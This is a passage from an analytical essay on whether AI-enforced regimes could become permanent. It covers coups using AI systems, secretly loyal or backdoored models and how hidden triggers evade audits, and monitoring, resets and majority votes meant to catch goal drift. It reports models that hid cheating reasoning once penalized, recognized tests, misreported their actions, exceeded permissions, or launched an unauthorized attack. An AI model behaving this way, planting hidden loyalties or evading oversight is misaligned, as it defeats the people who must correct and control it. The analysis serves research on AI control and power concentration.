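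Whoever has access to the command systems can give the enforcers orders that they will carry out. A general's hold over his officers takes years to build and a rival cannot copy it, but a password or cryptographic key can change hands in seconds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack, unlike other kinds of warfare, can give the attacker control of the military power it disables. A member of the ruling group could therefore gain a great deal of power overnight.

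Compute, the hardware on which the AI systems run, is more like an old-fashioned power base. Data centers have owners, buildings and power lines, so several people can each control a share of them. If three rulers ran their own enforcers on 25%, 33% and 42% of the hardware, their shares would nearly match the stable group of 3, 4 and 5. Private companies could also belong to such a group. In Carvalho's scenario, the leading AI companies become political actors that could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country critical applications. He says this depends on advanced AI continuing to need large capital expenditure and proprietary knowledge.

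A member of the group who trains the AI enforcers, or can update them, can decide whose orders they follow, which makes the other members' keys and hardware useless. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* stresses how much would depend on the goals that builders give such systems once the systems run the economy, the government and the military. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy*, a forum post, gives the example of a Pentagon research agency that builds the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If the head of the training program decided to seize power, the president's formal authority over him would not help, because whoever controls the system can defeat any opposition.

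The real ruling group of an automated regime may include people who hold no political office, and the ruler may not know who they all are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overturns the existing political or military authority. An engineer or an outside hacker could do this by planting a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the system.

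Snap coups would need fewer people than most past coups did. Plotters had to recruit officers and risked exposure each time they approached one, but an engineer with the right access might not have to tell anyone.

### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed study of how a small group could use AI to seize power. It identifies three things that would make this easier. AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader, who would then not need the cooperation of people who might refuse. A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, giving them an advantage in weapons, strategy and hacking. Finally, AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person while seeming to serve everyone, and could pass that loyalty on to the systems they help build.

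Work on secret loyalties mainly addresses seizures of power from existing institutions, including by heads of government and of AI companies, but a regime meant to be permanent would face the same threat. A security chief, an engineer, an impatient heir or one of three co-rulers could build a secret loyalty into the regime's enforcers, leaving the regime dependent on forces that would obey someone else.

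In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use "principal" for the person or body that a model secretly serves. They report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This case is weaker evidence, since a model might do that without anyone having intended it.

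Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties by two properties. One is how broad a range of conditions activates the loyalty, from a single trigger the attacker chose to a constant assessment of the situation. The other is how much freedom the model has, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it judges useful.

A plotter has to choose between a model that waits for a narrow trigger and one that acts on its own judgment. A narrow trigger is very hard to find by testing. If it were a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^24 possible sequences, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 32 million years. But a model that waits for one phrase and then does one thing is useful only if the plotter has correctly guessed what he will need. A model that watches for opportunities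 and acts on its own judgment could serve its principal for centuries, but it would give inspectors far more chances to notice it.

Defenders of the permanence thesis can reply that a dominant institution could go beyond black-box audits, examining the training data and the models' internal workings for as long as it liked. Kwon and colleagues themselves think the threat can be addressed. Their proposals include building models with known secret loyalties to test how well existing defenses detect them.

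The reply works better against hidden loyalties inserted later than against those inserted at the founding. A regime that stopped retraining its enforcers would give plotters few chances to insert one. But if the inspectors missed a hidden loyalty at the start, the error correction that Finnveden and colleagues rely on would preserve it as exactly as it preserved the regime's goals. Resetting the systems to their original versions would restore the loyalty every time.

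Even a false suspicion could split a ruling group. If each of three co-rulers thinks that another may have planted a secret loyalty in one of the regime's systems, each has a reason to strike before his rival can use it. None of them can easily prove his innocence, because a system with a well-hidden trigger behaves like one without a trigger until someone gives the signal.

### AI surveillance of the elite

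A ruler could use AI to watch his colleagues. Suppose a coup needs ten conspirators and each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot. The plot then stays secret about 60% of the time. If AI monitoring raises each person's chance of exposing it to 50%, the chance of secrecy falls to 0.1%. If the risk of a coup is modeled as constant from year to year, this would cut the danger from large conspiracies several hundredfold.

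Surveillance is much less effective against a plot that involves one person. An engineer who acts alone at the same 50% risk escapes detection half the time. The most capable plotters may also be the people who run the surveillance. In 1979 the director of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. An automated system would need no director with his own ambitions, but someone would still decide what it looks for and who sees the results.

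Svolik argues that a dictator and his allies share power more successfully when they can monitor each other, so it matters who sees the results of surveillance. Bodies with formal rules and regular meetings, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, help because members can see whether the leader is keeping to the power-sharing agreement. Surveillance that all members could use to watch each other would do the same more thoroughly, and might prevent coups that start from a misunderstanding.

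Surveillance that reports only to the leader would let him remove his allies one at a time, before they could combine against him. The allies can foresee this. Their best chance to remove him would be before he switched the system on, so installing it could provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. If he got through that period, the ruling group could no longer threaten him, and its splits would have ended in one-man rule, as Tullock expected.

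### Bargains that AI enforces

Co-rulers who do not want to become one man's subjects could instead use AI to enforce agreements with each other. Svolik's first condition is that no independent authority can enforce agreements among those at the top, but a jointly built AI could be that authority. The rulers would write down how they will divide power and wealth, build enforcers that obey the agreement rather than any one of them, and hand over their separate forces. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about how long such a system could keep to its goals, a compromise among three rival rulers could last as long as any other goal.

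A jointly built system that holds all the power is a stronger reply than surveillance because it removes the reason to plot. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, members use their own power to expel each other. If the system held all the power, a member who grew richer or cleverer than his colleagues could not expel them, so changes in relative strength that would otherwise be fatal over a million years would stop mattering.

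To reach that point, each ruler would have to give up his own forces, and whoever did so first would be at the mercy of the others. They could disarm in small, equal steps, as states do under some arms treaties, but the last steps would be the most dangerous, because a ruler who had hidden a small reserve could then defeat the others.

They would also have to trust the machine, since each member's engineers could build in a secret loyalty. Mutual inspection would help, because each side has a strong motive to find what the others have hidden, but it would protect the members only if their inspectors were about equally skilled. If one member's engineers were far better than the rest, he could cheat undetected.

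The most lasting difficulty is amendment. If nobody can change an agreement, a case will sooner or later arise that its writers did not foresee, and the enforcers will have to interpret it without help. If the members can change it, they keep some power over the system and can form factions over how to use it. Suppose that each of three members holds a key and any two keys can amend the agreement. In the coalition model, this arrangement is unstable because two members can vote out the third, and neither can then expel the other, since their shares are equal. Shares of 3, 4 and 5 would be safer, because the smaller member of any such pair could be expelled next.

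Requiring all three keys would solve this problem, because no pair could act against the third. But then any member could block every change, whether out of spite or to get a better deal, and if one died or disappeared, the agreement could never be changed. The members could appoint replacements, but that would let new people into the group. Compromises between these rules are possible, but all of them give up some protection against factions to allow some ability to repair mistakes.

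### One-man rule

A single ruler has no one to split from. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whom their allies can still threaten with rebellion, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Fidel Castro, an established autocrat, ruled Cuba for about half a century. Established autocrats usually lose power for reasons other than a rebellion by their allies. A stroke killed Stalin, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein.

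An ageless world ruler with loyal AI enforcers would be largely safe from all three threats. The record of established autocrats is therefore encouraging for would-be permanent rulers, but it is short, and all of those autocrats had some allies.

Svolik thinks few leaders become established autocrats, because their allies usually stop or remove them first. This rarity matters less over a long period, because a contested autocracy can turn into one-man rule at any time. A sole ruler with AI enforcers would not need allies, so no new group of rivals would have to form around him. If each contested autocracy has some chance of ending this way, and the chance does not shrink, repeated splits will eventually produce a sole ruler. The instability of small groups could therefore be one route to a permanent regime, though skeptics present it as an obstacle.

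One-man rule leaves the ruler's body and mind vulnerable. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarizes a study of autocracies between 1946 and 2010, which found that elites replace a leader through an insider coup when he has little personal control. As his control grows, they turn to coups that overthrow the whole regime, and when it is greatest they resort to assassination because a coordinated coup is too risky. Assassination accounted for only 20 of Svolik's 303 cases, but it does more damage to a regime that depends on one person.

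A ruler might keep digital copies of himself as a safeguard. A stored copy would be no danger to him, but two copies running at once would form a ruling group of two, and their different experiences might lead them to want different things. A rival could also take power without killing the ruler, by stealing or forging whatever the enforcers accept as proof of his identity. And nobody could overrule the ruler if he had a change of heart or lost his judgment.

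A ruler who relied on machines would also depend on anyone who understood them better than he did. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), discusses why dictators appoint loyalists to posts that require competence. Capable, obedient software would spare a ruler the choice between loyalty and competence for most posts. He would still need someone to check the software for hidden loyalty to someone else, and anyone skilled enough to find it would also be skilled enough to plant it.

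A ruler who trusted no human to oversee his AI enforcers would have to rely on other AI systems or on his own ability to judge them. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because he has to trust the systems and cannot easily use people to control them at the same time. If he had removed every human who could betray him, nobody would be left to warn him if the enforcers stopped obeying.

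## Whether AI enforcers stay faithful to their instructions

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI enforcers would depend on the enforcers instead, and the permanence thesis requires them to keep doing what the regime's founders wanted. Skeptics doubt that they would, because enforcers have to learn about the world to do their work, and learning can change what a system pursues. Even if such changes were rare, the skeptics argue, they would eventually affect enough enforcers to bring the regime down.

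### Four kinds of error

An enforcer can depart from its founders' wishes for four different reasons. Suppose the founders order their enforcers to arrest anyone who plots violence against the state.

| Error | How it might arise |
|---|---|
| Corrupted data | Radiation flips a few bits in the stored order, and the enforcers follow the altered version |
| Goal learned wrongly from the start | Trainers reward the enforcers for cases that inspectors approve, so the enforcers learn to build convincing cases instead of true ones |
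| Goal drift | The enforcers begin with the right goal, but after years of reading informers' reports they treat all criticism as plotting |
| Outdated instruction | Neither the order nor the enforcers change, but people can now copy their minds onto computers, and the order does not say whether deleting a copy counts as violence |

These errors look much alike from outside, because in each case the enforcers arrest the wrong people. It can even be unclear whether anything has gone wrong. Armies that test AI agents already have this problem, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). An agent that reorders its priorities may be responding properly to new intelligence, or it may have misread its commander's intent. Researchers have proposed measures such as goal-drift indices, but testers have no accepted criterion for telling the two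 apart.

### Why corrupted data is almost a solved problem

Computers store information as discrete symbols, so anyone with enough intact copies can repair a damaged one exactly. Suppose five computers hold the same order, each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If the enforcers follow the version that most copies contain, the majority can fail only if at least three copies are wrong. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 (10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², plus much smaller terms for four or five errors).

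A permanent regime would have to repeat the check many times. If each copy had a 1% chance of damage every year, and the regime compared and repaired all the copies once a year, a majority of five copies would be damaged in the same year about ten times in a million years. With nine copies, the chance of this happening even once in that time would be 1.2%, and with fifteen, about 1 in 1.7 million.

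Some ways of protecting stored information are more efficient than plain copying. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the noisy channel theorem from information theory, which implies that for a long enough message, a modest fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as desired. To guard against errors during a calculation, a system can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The total work for *w* operations then grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so going from a million operations to a billion increases the work per operation by only 50%. Few applications use this method because ordinary hardware is already so reliable.

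### Faults that copies share

Five copies are this reliable only if their errors are independent. Suppose that one time in 10,000 a shared fault, such as a flaw in software that all five computers run, makes every copy wrong at once. This is ten times as likely as a majority of the copies erring independently, so adding more copies would hardly help. With nine, the chance of a majority erring independently would fall to about 1 in 80 million, but the total chance of failure would fall by only about 9%.

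Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all its data at once, however well the data is encoded. They propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost.

Keeping copies of an AI enforcer far apart protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against flaws in the enforcer itself. Every copy has the same flaws, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Error correction guarantees only that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. As the same authors point out, it doesn't protect against changes that result from correct processing. If an enforcer draws the wrong lesson from its work, error correction preserves that lesson too.

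A regime could reduce shared faults by using several unrelated designs for its enforcers. It would then have to teach the founders' goals to each design separately. Enforcers of different designs would also disagree more often for innocent reasons, and someone would have to decide which was right.

### Defenses against goal drift

Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that drift would be exceptionally rare. Since this is hard to be sure of, they describe how an institution could stay on course even if individual systems sometimes changed. They propose limiting the power of systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and giving as much control as possible to systems that have changed little.

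An institution could regularly reset most of its AI enforcers to a thoroughly tested state. For a new or important question, it could start a fresh copy of an AI that knows the founders' goals and tell it only what it needs to decide the case. Frequent resets give a system less time to drift, and testers need to examine only short stretches of work. Resets also erase what the system has learned, which limits how much a regime that has to adapt can rely on them.

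Some work, such as engineering, needs long experience. Less experienced copies of the same AI could supervise the AI engineer, which would need their approval for every new design. The supervisors might not be able to judge each decision, but they could block a catastrophic one. They could also monitor parts of the engineer's internal computations for a change of goals without reading the material that caused it, since that material might change their goals too. If even a few supervisors noticed a problem, the institution could reset both the engineer and the other supervisors.

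Where drift is random, the institution could put the same question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. On important decisions, it could give fresh copies the evidence in different orders and check whether their verdicts differ. A verdict that depends on the order is one of three proposed signs of drift, along with a plain contradiction of the original values and reasoning that the original version of the system would reject if it heard a fair summary.

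The last defense is to avoid dangerous questions. If an argument regularly divides the copies or seems to corrupt those that consider it, the institution could settle for a safe but imperfect decision, then build a simple AI to recognize the argument and keep it from reaching the other AIs. At the extreme, the institution could ban philosophy or stop all technological progress. Even an incoherent set of values might survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover that it was incoherent.

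The authors doubt that testing would be enough, because testers cannot create every situation an enforcer will meet. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of some enormous number, which are easy to check by multiplication but practically impossible for testers to find. They suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets something clearly unprecedented, and examining its internal workings. They are unsure how well anyone will be able to read those workings. By 2023 an OpenAI team understood one small part of a neural network in great detail, after a lot of effort. AI might do the rest of this work, and the authors think an institution that selected its systems for transparency, and made large sacrifices for it, would more likely than not succeed.

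They regard shifts in the meaning of concepts as an especially difficult problem. A goal such as protecting the state depends on the system's concept of a state. If later learning changes that concept, it is unclear what the system will do, even though the wording of the goal stays the same. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

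These defenses do little about a goal that the enforcers learned wrongly from the start. Like a secret loyalty planted at the founding, it survives every reset, and the supervisors and voters share it. The founders would have to find the mistake before they handed over power, when they would have the least experience of how the enforcers behave in power. Outdated instructions are also hard to handle. A fresh copy can interpret an old order, but if the world has changed a lot, the copy must first learn much about it, and that learning may change its goals.

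### Whether values can form a protected module

If an AI system kept its goals in a separate part that learning could not alter, it would mostly need to preserve that part to stay faithful to its instructions. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson notes that some people imagine AI with this "value modularity". He says there are many good reasons to doubt it, though he does not list them there.

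Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, and their example supports Hanson's objection. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that human values seem to be a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI goals are similar, new experience could occasionally shift them. Resets, supervision and votes are meant to handle such shifts. Hanson's objection therefore makes the permanence thesis depend on those defenses as well as on reliable storage, but does not refute it.

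The paper also argues that AI systems need not share the human causes of drift. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave out many of these causes, but not learning, which an enforcer needs to do its job.

Training spreads the dispositions of today's language models across billions of parameters rather than storing their goals separately. Users give these models instructions as text, which is the nearest thing the models have to a protected goal because an operator can keep it word for word. Several groups have tested whether the models' behavior stays as constant as the text.

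### Experiments on language-model agents

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A standing instruction gave each model a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers then sent the models news stories about more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, which were meant to push them toward the opposite goal but never ordered them to adopt it. In other runs, the instruction told the model to pursue profit for a while as a step toward cutting emissions, then switch back.

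The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure or detour, and scored drift from 0 (none) to 1. They ran each test with 20 different random settings. When the instruction only stated the goal, every model drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell significantly when a sentence was added telling the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

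The models differed most when they had to switch back from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing that goal for only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have sold. All the models were more prone to drift by failing to act than by acting wrongly.

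Arike's team then looked for the cause of the drift. The models drifted much less when the team replaced the temporary phase with a long stretch of meaningless repetition, so length alone was not the main problem. Drift increased when the team filled the record with nonsense replies that seemed to come from the model itself. The team concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behavior, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

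If that is right, habit would help keep an enforcer faithful as long as its job stayed the same, but it could drift when its orders required something new. A regime that had stopped changing would therefore face less risk of this kind of drift than one that kept developing.

Newer models did better on the same test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 rounds in models from 2025, though GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run badly for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while some others seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In a simulated emergency room, however, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after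 taking over from a model under pressure.

Such inherited drift would threaten a regime's resets and supervision. A fresh copy of an enforcer starts without its predecessor's bad habits, but it may need to read the predecessor's records to continue or check its work, and may pick up the habits from them.

A system can also drift because its orders conflict with what it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a standing instruction that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. They tested each condition in ten runs of 12 programming tasks. In some runs, comments in the code urged the agent to break the instruction. When GPT-5 mini was told to put speed first and the comments argued for security, it followed the instruction at first but was breaking it in every run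 by the ninth task. When the instruction favored security and the comments favored speed, it mostly followed the instruction.

The models did not always drift toward protective values. Grok Code Fast 1 was told to protect users' privacy, but it often exposed their data after reading comments about how useful the data would be. The researchers concede that the codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived. Still, their results suggest that AI enforcers are most likely to stray from orders that contradict their training. A tyrant who adapted commercial assistants for police work could have this problem, while one who trained enforcers from scratch might avoid most of it.

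In these tests of drift under pressure, the model's behavior drifted from its instruction even though the exact wording stayed in its context. This supports Hanson's doubt that stored goals are enough to keep an AI faithful.

### Memory and incomplete resets

Some failures that look like drift have a simple cause and an easy remedy. An agent that works for a long time accumulates more text than it can process at once, so its software periodically replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what this does to standing rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside a company. In 1,323 sessions with seven models, no model broke a rule while its full text was in view. After one round of summarizing, the models broke the rules 30% of the time.

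The summaries had often left the rules out. In the five models that Chen checked most closely, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. Putting the rule back after every summary eliminated violations in the main tests and took about 47 tokens, though Chen also reports cases where the method fails. The models' own training gave some protection. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not deleting a live database. A regime's peculiar decrees would resemble the company rules unless the regime trained its enforcers to follow them.

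Retained memories can also cause harm. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stored notes about a user's character, such as impatience or frugality, and then set tasks where these traits should not have mattered. The notes distorted the choices of all eight models tested. The rate of degraded choices was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral. Neither warnings in the instructions nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

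A reset that leaves such memories in place may not restore the old behavior. In a *Layered Mutability* (2026) experiment, agents received an altered description of themselves and collected 50 memories while using it. When the experimenters restored the original description but kept the memories, the agents' answers stayed almost as far from the original ones as they had been before the reset. The memories may have preserved the change, though the experimenters also suggest that their way of measuring drift could explain the result.

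If they had cleared the memories too, the models would have received the same input as at the beginning, and any remaining difference would have been random. A complete reset therefore removes drift in these systems. A regime that wanted its enforcers to keep any of their experience could only reset them partially, and it could not be sure that the experience they kept was harmless.

### Incidents in 2026

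Laboratory tests involve deliberate pressure, but AI companies have also found unfaithful behavior in their own most advanced systems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that it also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not publicly identify.

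The decline likely came from the model's greater persistence, which matters to any regime that wants its enforcers to be both diligent and obedient. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved at finishing tasks that earlier models abandoned too soon. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

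The model seems to have learned the wrong goal in training, since the fault appeared between one version and the next and there is no sign that it built up during use. Each new generation of enforcers would carry a similar risk, which a regime could avoid by never upgrading. The case also gives some support to the permanence thesis, because OpenAI detected the problem before release and held the model back. But the evidence is weak, since the news reports rely on one newspaper's interview and give no measurements.

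A July 2026 incident bears more directly on supervision and votes. During a cybersecurity exercise, hundreds of OpenAI's agents launched an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

According to Digital Trends, the agents broke out while trying to complete their assignment, which again suggests that they had learned their goal wrongly, giving too little weight to the limits around it. The attack matters for a permanent regime because majority votes and mutual supervision work only if most copies stay faithful. Hundreds of these agents took part in the same attack, so a vote among them would not have stopped it.

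### What tests lasting hours can show about centuries

The longest runs in the investment-fund experiments covered about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Arike and colleagues note that agents were already producing millions of tokens on problems that take a human expert an hour. They consider their own test too simple to measure drift reliably in the best models.

Even a perfect score in such a test does not rule out rare failures. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without a wrong purchase therefore show only that its rate of wrong purchases was probably below 1.2% per run. An enforcer that did one comparable stretch of work each day and went wrong 1.2% of the time would have about a 1% chance of getting through a year without a lapse.

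To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need enforcers whose yearly risk of failure was no higher than 1 in 1.4 million. By the same rule, it would need about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that its enforcers met that standard.

The best reply to the complaint that nobody can test an AI system for a million years is that a regime can run many copies at once and reset them often. A million copies could accumulate 4.3 million years of experience in a little over four years. Frequent resets would make this evidence more relevant. If no enforcer ever worked for more than a month before a reset, testers would need to know only how one behaves in its first month, which they could observe as often as they liked.

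The reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that the copies' failures are independent. If all million share a flaw that appears only in a rare situation, testing them all in ordinary situations is no more likely to reveal it than testing one. The second is that the tests resemble the situations the enforcers will meet. Testers in the founding decade cannot reproduce the politics and technology of the year 500,000, and resetting an enforcer does not bring back the world it was built for. A regime could make the second assumption hold by preventing almost all change, but then its society would never develop.

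Tests can also mislead when the system recognizes them. Menon and colleagues found signs in some transcripts that the models had detected the experiment. An enforcer that behaves well only when observed would pass any number of tests, so the testers would also need to understand its internal workings.

The experiments are a poor guide to how fast AI enforcers would drift in a future regime. The 2025 models resisted pressure that had caused drift in the 2024 models, so later systems may be steadier still, and a regime could choose the steadiest. But the experiments do show that drift can have several separate causes, including habit, inherited records, conflict with training and leftover memories. A regime would have to control all of these, along with any not yet discovered.

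### Who would rule if the enforcers drifted

If drift eventually defeated every defense, the human rulers would lose power, and who took over would depend on how the enforcers had drifted. If different enforcers changed in different ways, some becoming lax and others overzealous, the regime would weaken and people might regain some control. But majority votes and supervision are best at catching this scattered drift. Drift that most enforcers share is much more likely to get past them, because the supervisors and voters would have changed in the same way and would see nothing wrong. The defenses would therefore tend to stop the kind of drift that might free people. If the rulers still lost control, they would lose it to enforcers that agreed with one another, ran the economy and held all the weapons.

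Enforcers with new goals might treat people better than the old rulers did, but drift does not reliably make models kinder, as the model that gave up its users' privacy shows. Some of the drift that Saebo and colleagues observed was toward security and privacy, but the models had probably acquired those values from companies trying to build safe assistants. A tyrant's enforcers would have been trained differently.

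Unfaithful enforcers would disprove the claim that the founders' regime could last for a million years, but they could replace it with another permanent regime, which would weaken the skeptic's case. Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. But error correction and resets do not require a human ruler, so enforcers with a new shared goal could use the same methods to preserve it. If they also failed to prevent drift, the machines might rule under one set of goals after another for as long as they lasted, and people would have no more say in the later changes than in the first.

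## The conflict between technological progress and political control

Many of the ways a regime can keep its enforcers from drifting work best in a society that has stopped changing. Skeptics doubt that a regime can stop change without weakening itself. They argue that states draw wealth and military strength from new technology, which also gives subjects new ways to learn, organize and escape. Political scientists call this a dictator's dilemma, though they also use that name for an older problem about fear and loyalty.

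### Two problems with one name

In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe described an old problem for rulers. A ruler who punishes dissent leads everyone to profess loyalty, so he can't tell who supports him and who is waiting for a chance to remove him. Suppose 40% of his officers are disloyal but, because of fear, only 1% of all officers admit it. An officer who professes loyalty then has a 60.6% chance of being sincere, compared with 60% for officers in general. In Wintrobe's account, rulers respond by overpaying the people they depend on, which is expensive and still leaves them unsure who is loyal.

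A ruler who replaced his officers with AI enforcers might no longer need to care what officers think, but he would still have to know whether the enforcers were loyal. Punishment can make that harder to judge, as it can with human officers. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but largely stopped writing down its intention. A regime that penalized its enforcers for disloyal reasoning might also train them to hide it.

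In 1985 George Shultz, then the US secretary of state, wrote that communist governments faced a choice about information technology. They could stifle it and fall further behind economically, or allow it and gradually lose control. He did not think they could hold it back for long. In 1997 Christopher Kedzie, at the research institute RAND, called this the dictator's dilemma and compared countries to test it. The density of a country's email connections predicted how democratic it was better than income and other traditional predictors did. But few people had email then, and democracies may have adopted it sooner, so the correlation is weak evidence that networks undermine dictators. The dictator's dilemma resembles Caplan's dilemma about heirs who lose faith when they see freer countries.

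As an argument against permanence, the technological dilemma has three premises:

1. A regime needs innovation to stay strong.
2. Innovation needs open exchange of information.
3. Open exchange of information weakens the regime's control.

It follows that a regime must either grow weak or relax its control. The Soviet Union's collapse, six years after Shultz wrote, seemed to confirm this. But China has since become much richer and more technically advanced while censoring its internet, so at least one of the premises needs qualifying.

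### Why a ruler might block innovation

Some rulers resist new technology even when they know it would make their countries richer. In 2006 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published a model of this choice. Innovation enlarges the economy that a ruler draws his income from, but it can also upset the arrangements that keep him in office. Acemoglu and Robinson call this danger the political replacement effect.

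To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a ruler can take 100 from the economy as it is, 150 if he allows a new technology, and nothing if he loses power.

| Ruler's situation | Chance of keeping power if he blocks | Chance if he allows | Expected income if he blocks | Expected income if he allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong political competition | 50% | 45% | 50 | 67.5 |
| Partly secure | 95% | 60% | 95 | 90 |
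| Entrenched | 99.9% | 99% | 99.9 | 148.5 |
| Partly secure, with a foreign threat | 70% | 60% | 70 | 90 |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers who face strong competition allow new technology because they have little security to lose, and entrenched rulers allow it because they keep nearly all of their security either way. Partly secure rulers block it unless a foreign threat makes backwardness dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialized in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed development. Russia built railways on a large scale only after it lost the Crimean War.

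A dominant institution would be more entrenched than any past ruler, so under the model it would have little reason to fear progress. This weakens the skeptic's case, although the ruler in the table decides only once. If a regime had a 99% chance of surviving each disruptive invention, its chance of surviving a hundred of them would be about 37%. A ruler who cared about the next million years might therefore block inventions that a ruler who cared about his own income would welcome.

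### Surveillance that feeds innovation

The strongest evidence that control and innovation can support each other comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with contracts that police and other security agencies signed with makers of facial-recognition software. They analyzed the data by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative district below the province.

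When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Police in places where unrest was likely might have bought more anyway, so a second analysis used only the unrest that local weather helped predict. The effect was nearly twice as large.

They then tested whether the purchases worked by looking at how prefectures fared in weather that usually favors unrest. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Police AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the result probably does not come from well-run prefectures having both more software and less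 unrest. The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard of evidence.

The purchases also helped industry. Two years after winning a first security contract that followed unrest, firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. The team found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

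This is good evidence against a general conflict between repression and technical progress, but facial recognition is a favorable case because its main political use is to watch people. A regime that gains from cameras may still lose from encrypted messaging. The study also measures progress by counting software releases, which the researchers concede are mostly small improvements rather than breakthroughs. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability.

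Reducing protest does not make a regime permanent. Popular uprisings removed only 11% of the leaders in Svolik's count, so a tool that halved the risk of an uprising would lower a ruler's total risk of being removed by about 5%. Beraja and colleagues mention two earlier regimes that combined autocracy with frontier technology, the Soviet Union in aerospace and imperial Germany in chemistry. The Soviet Union lasted about seven decades and imperial Germany less than five.

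### Data that repression spoils

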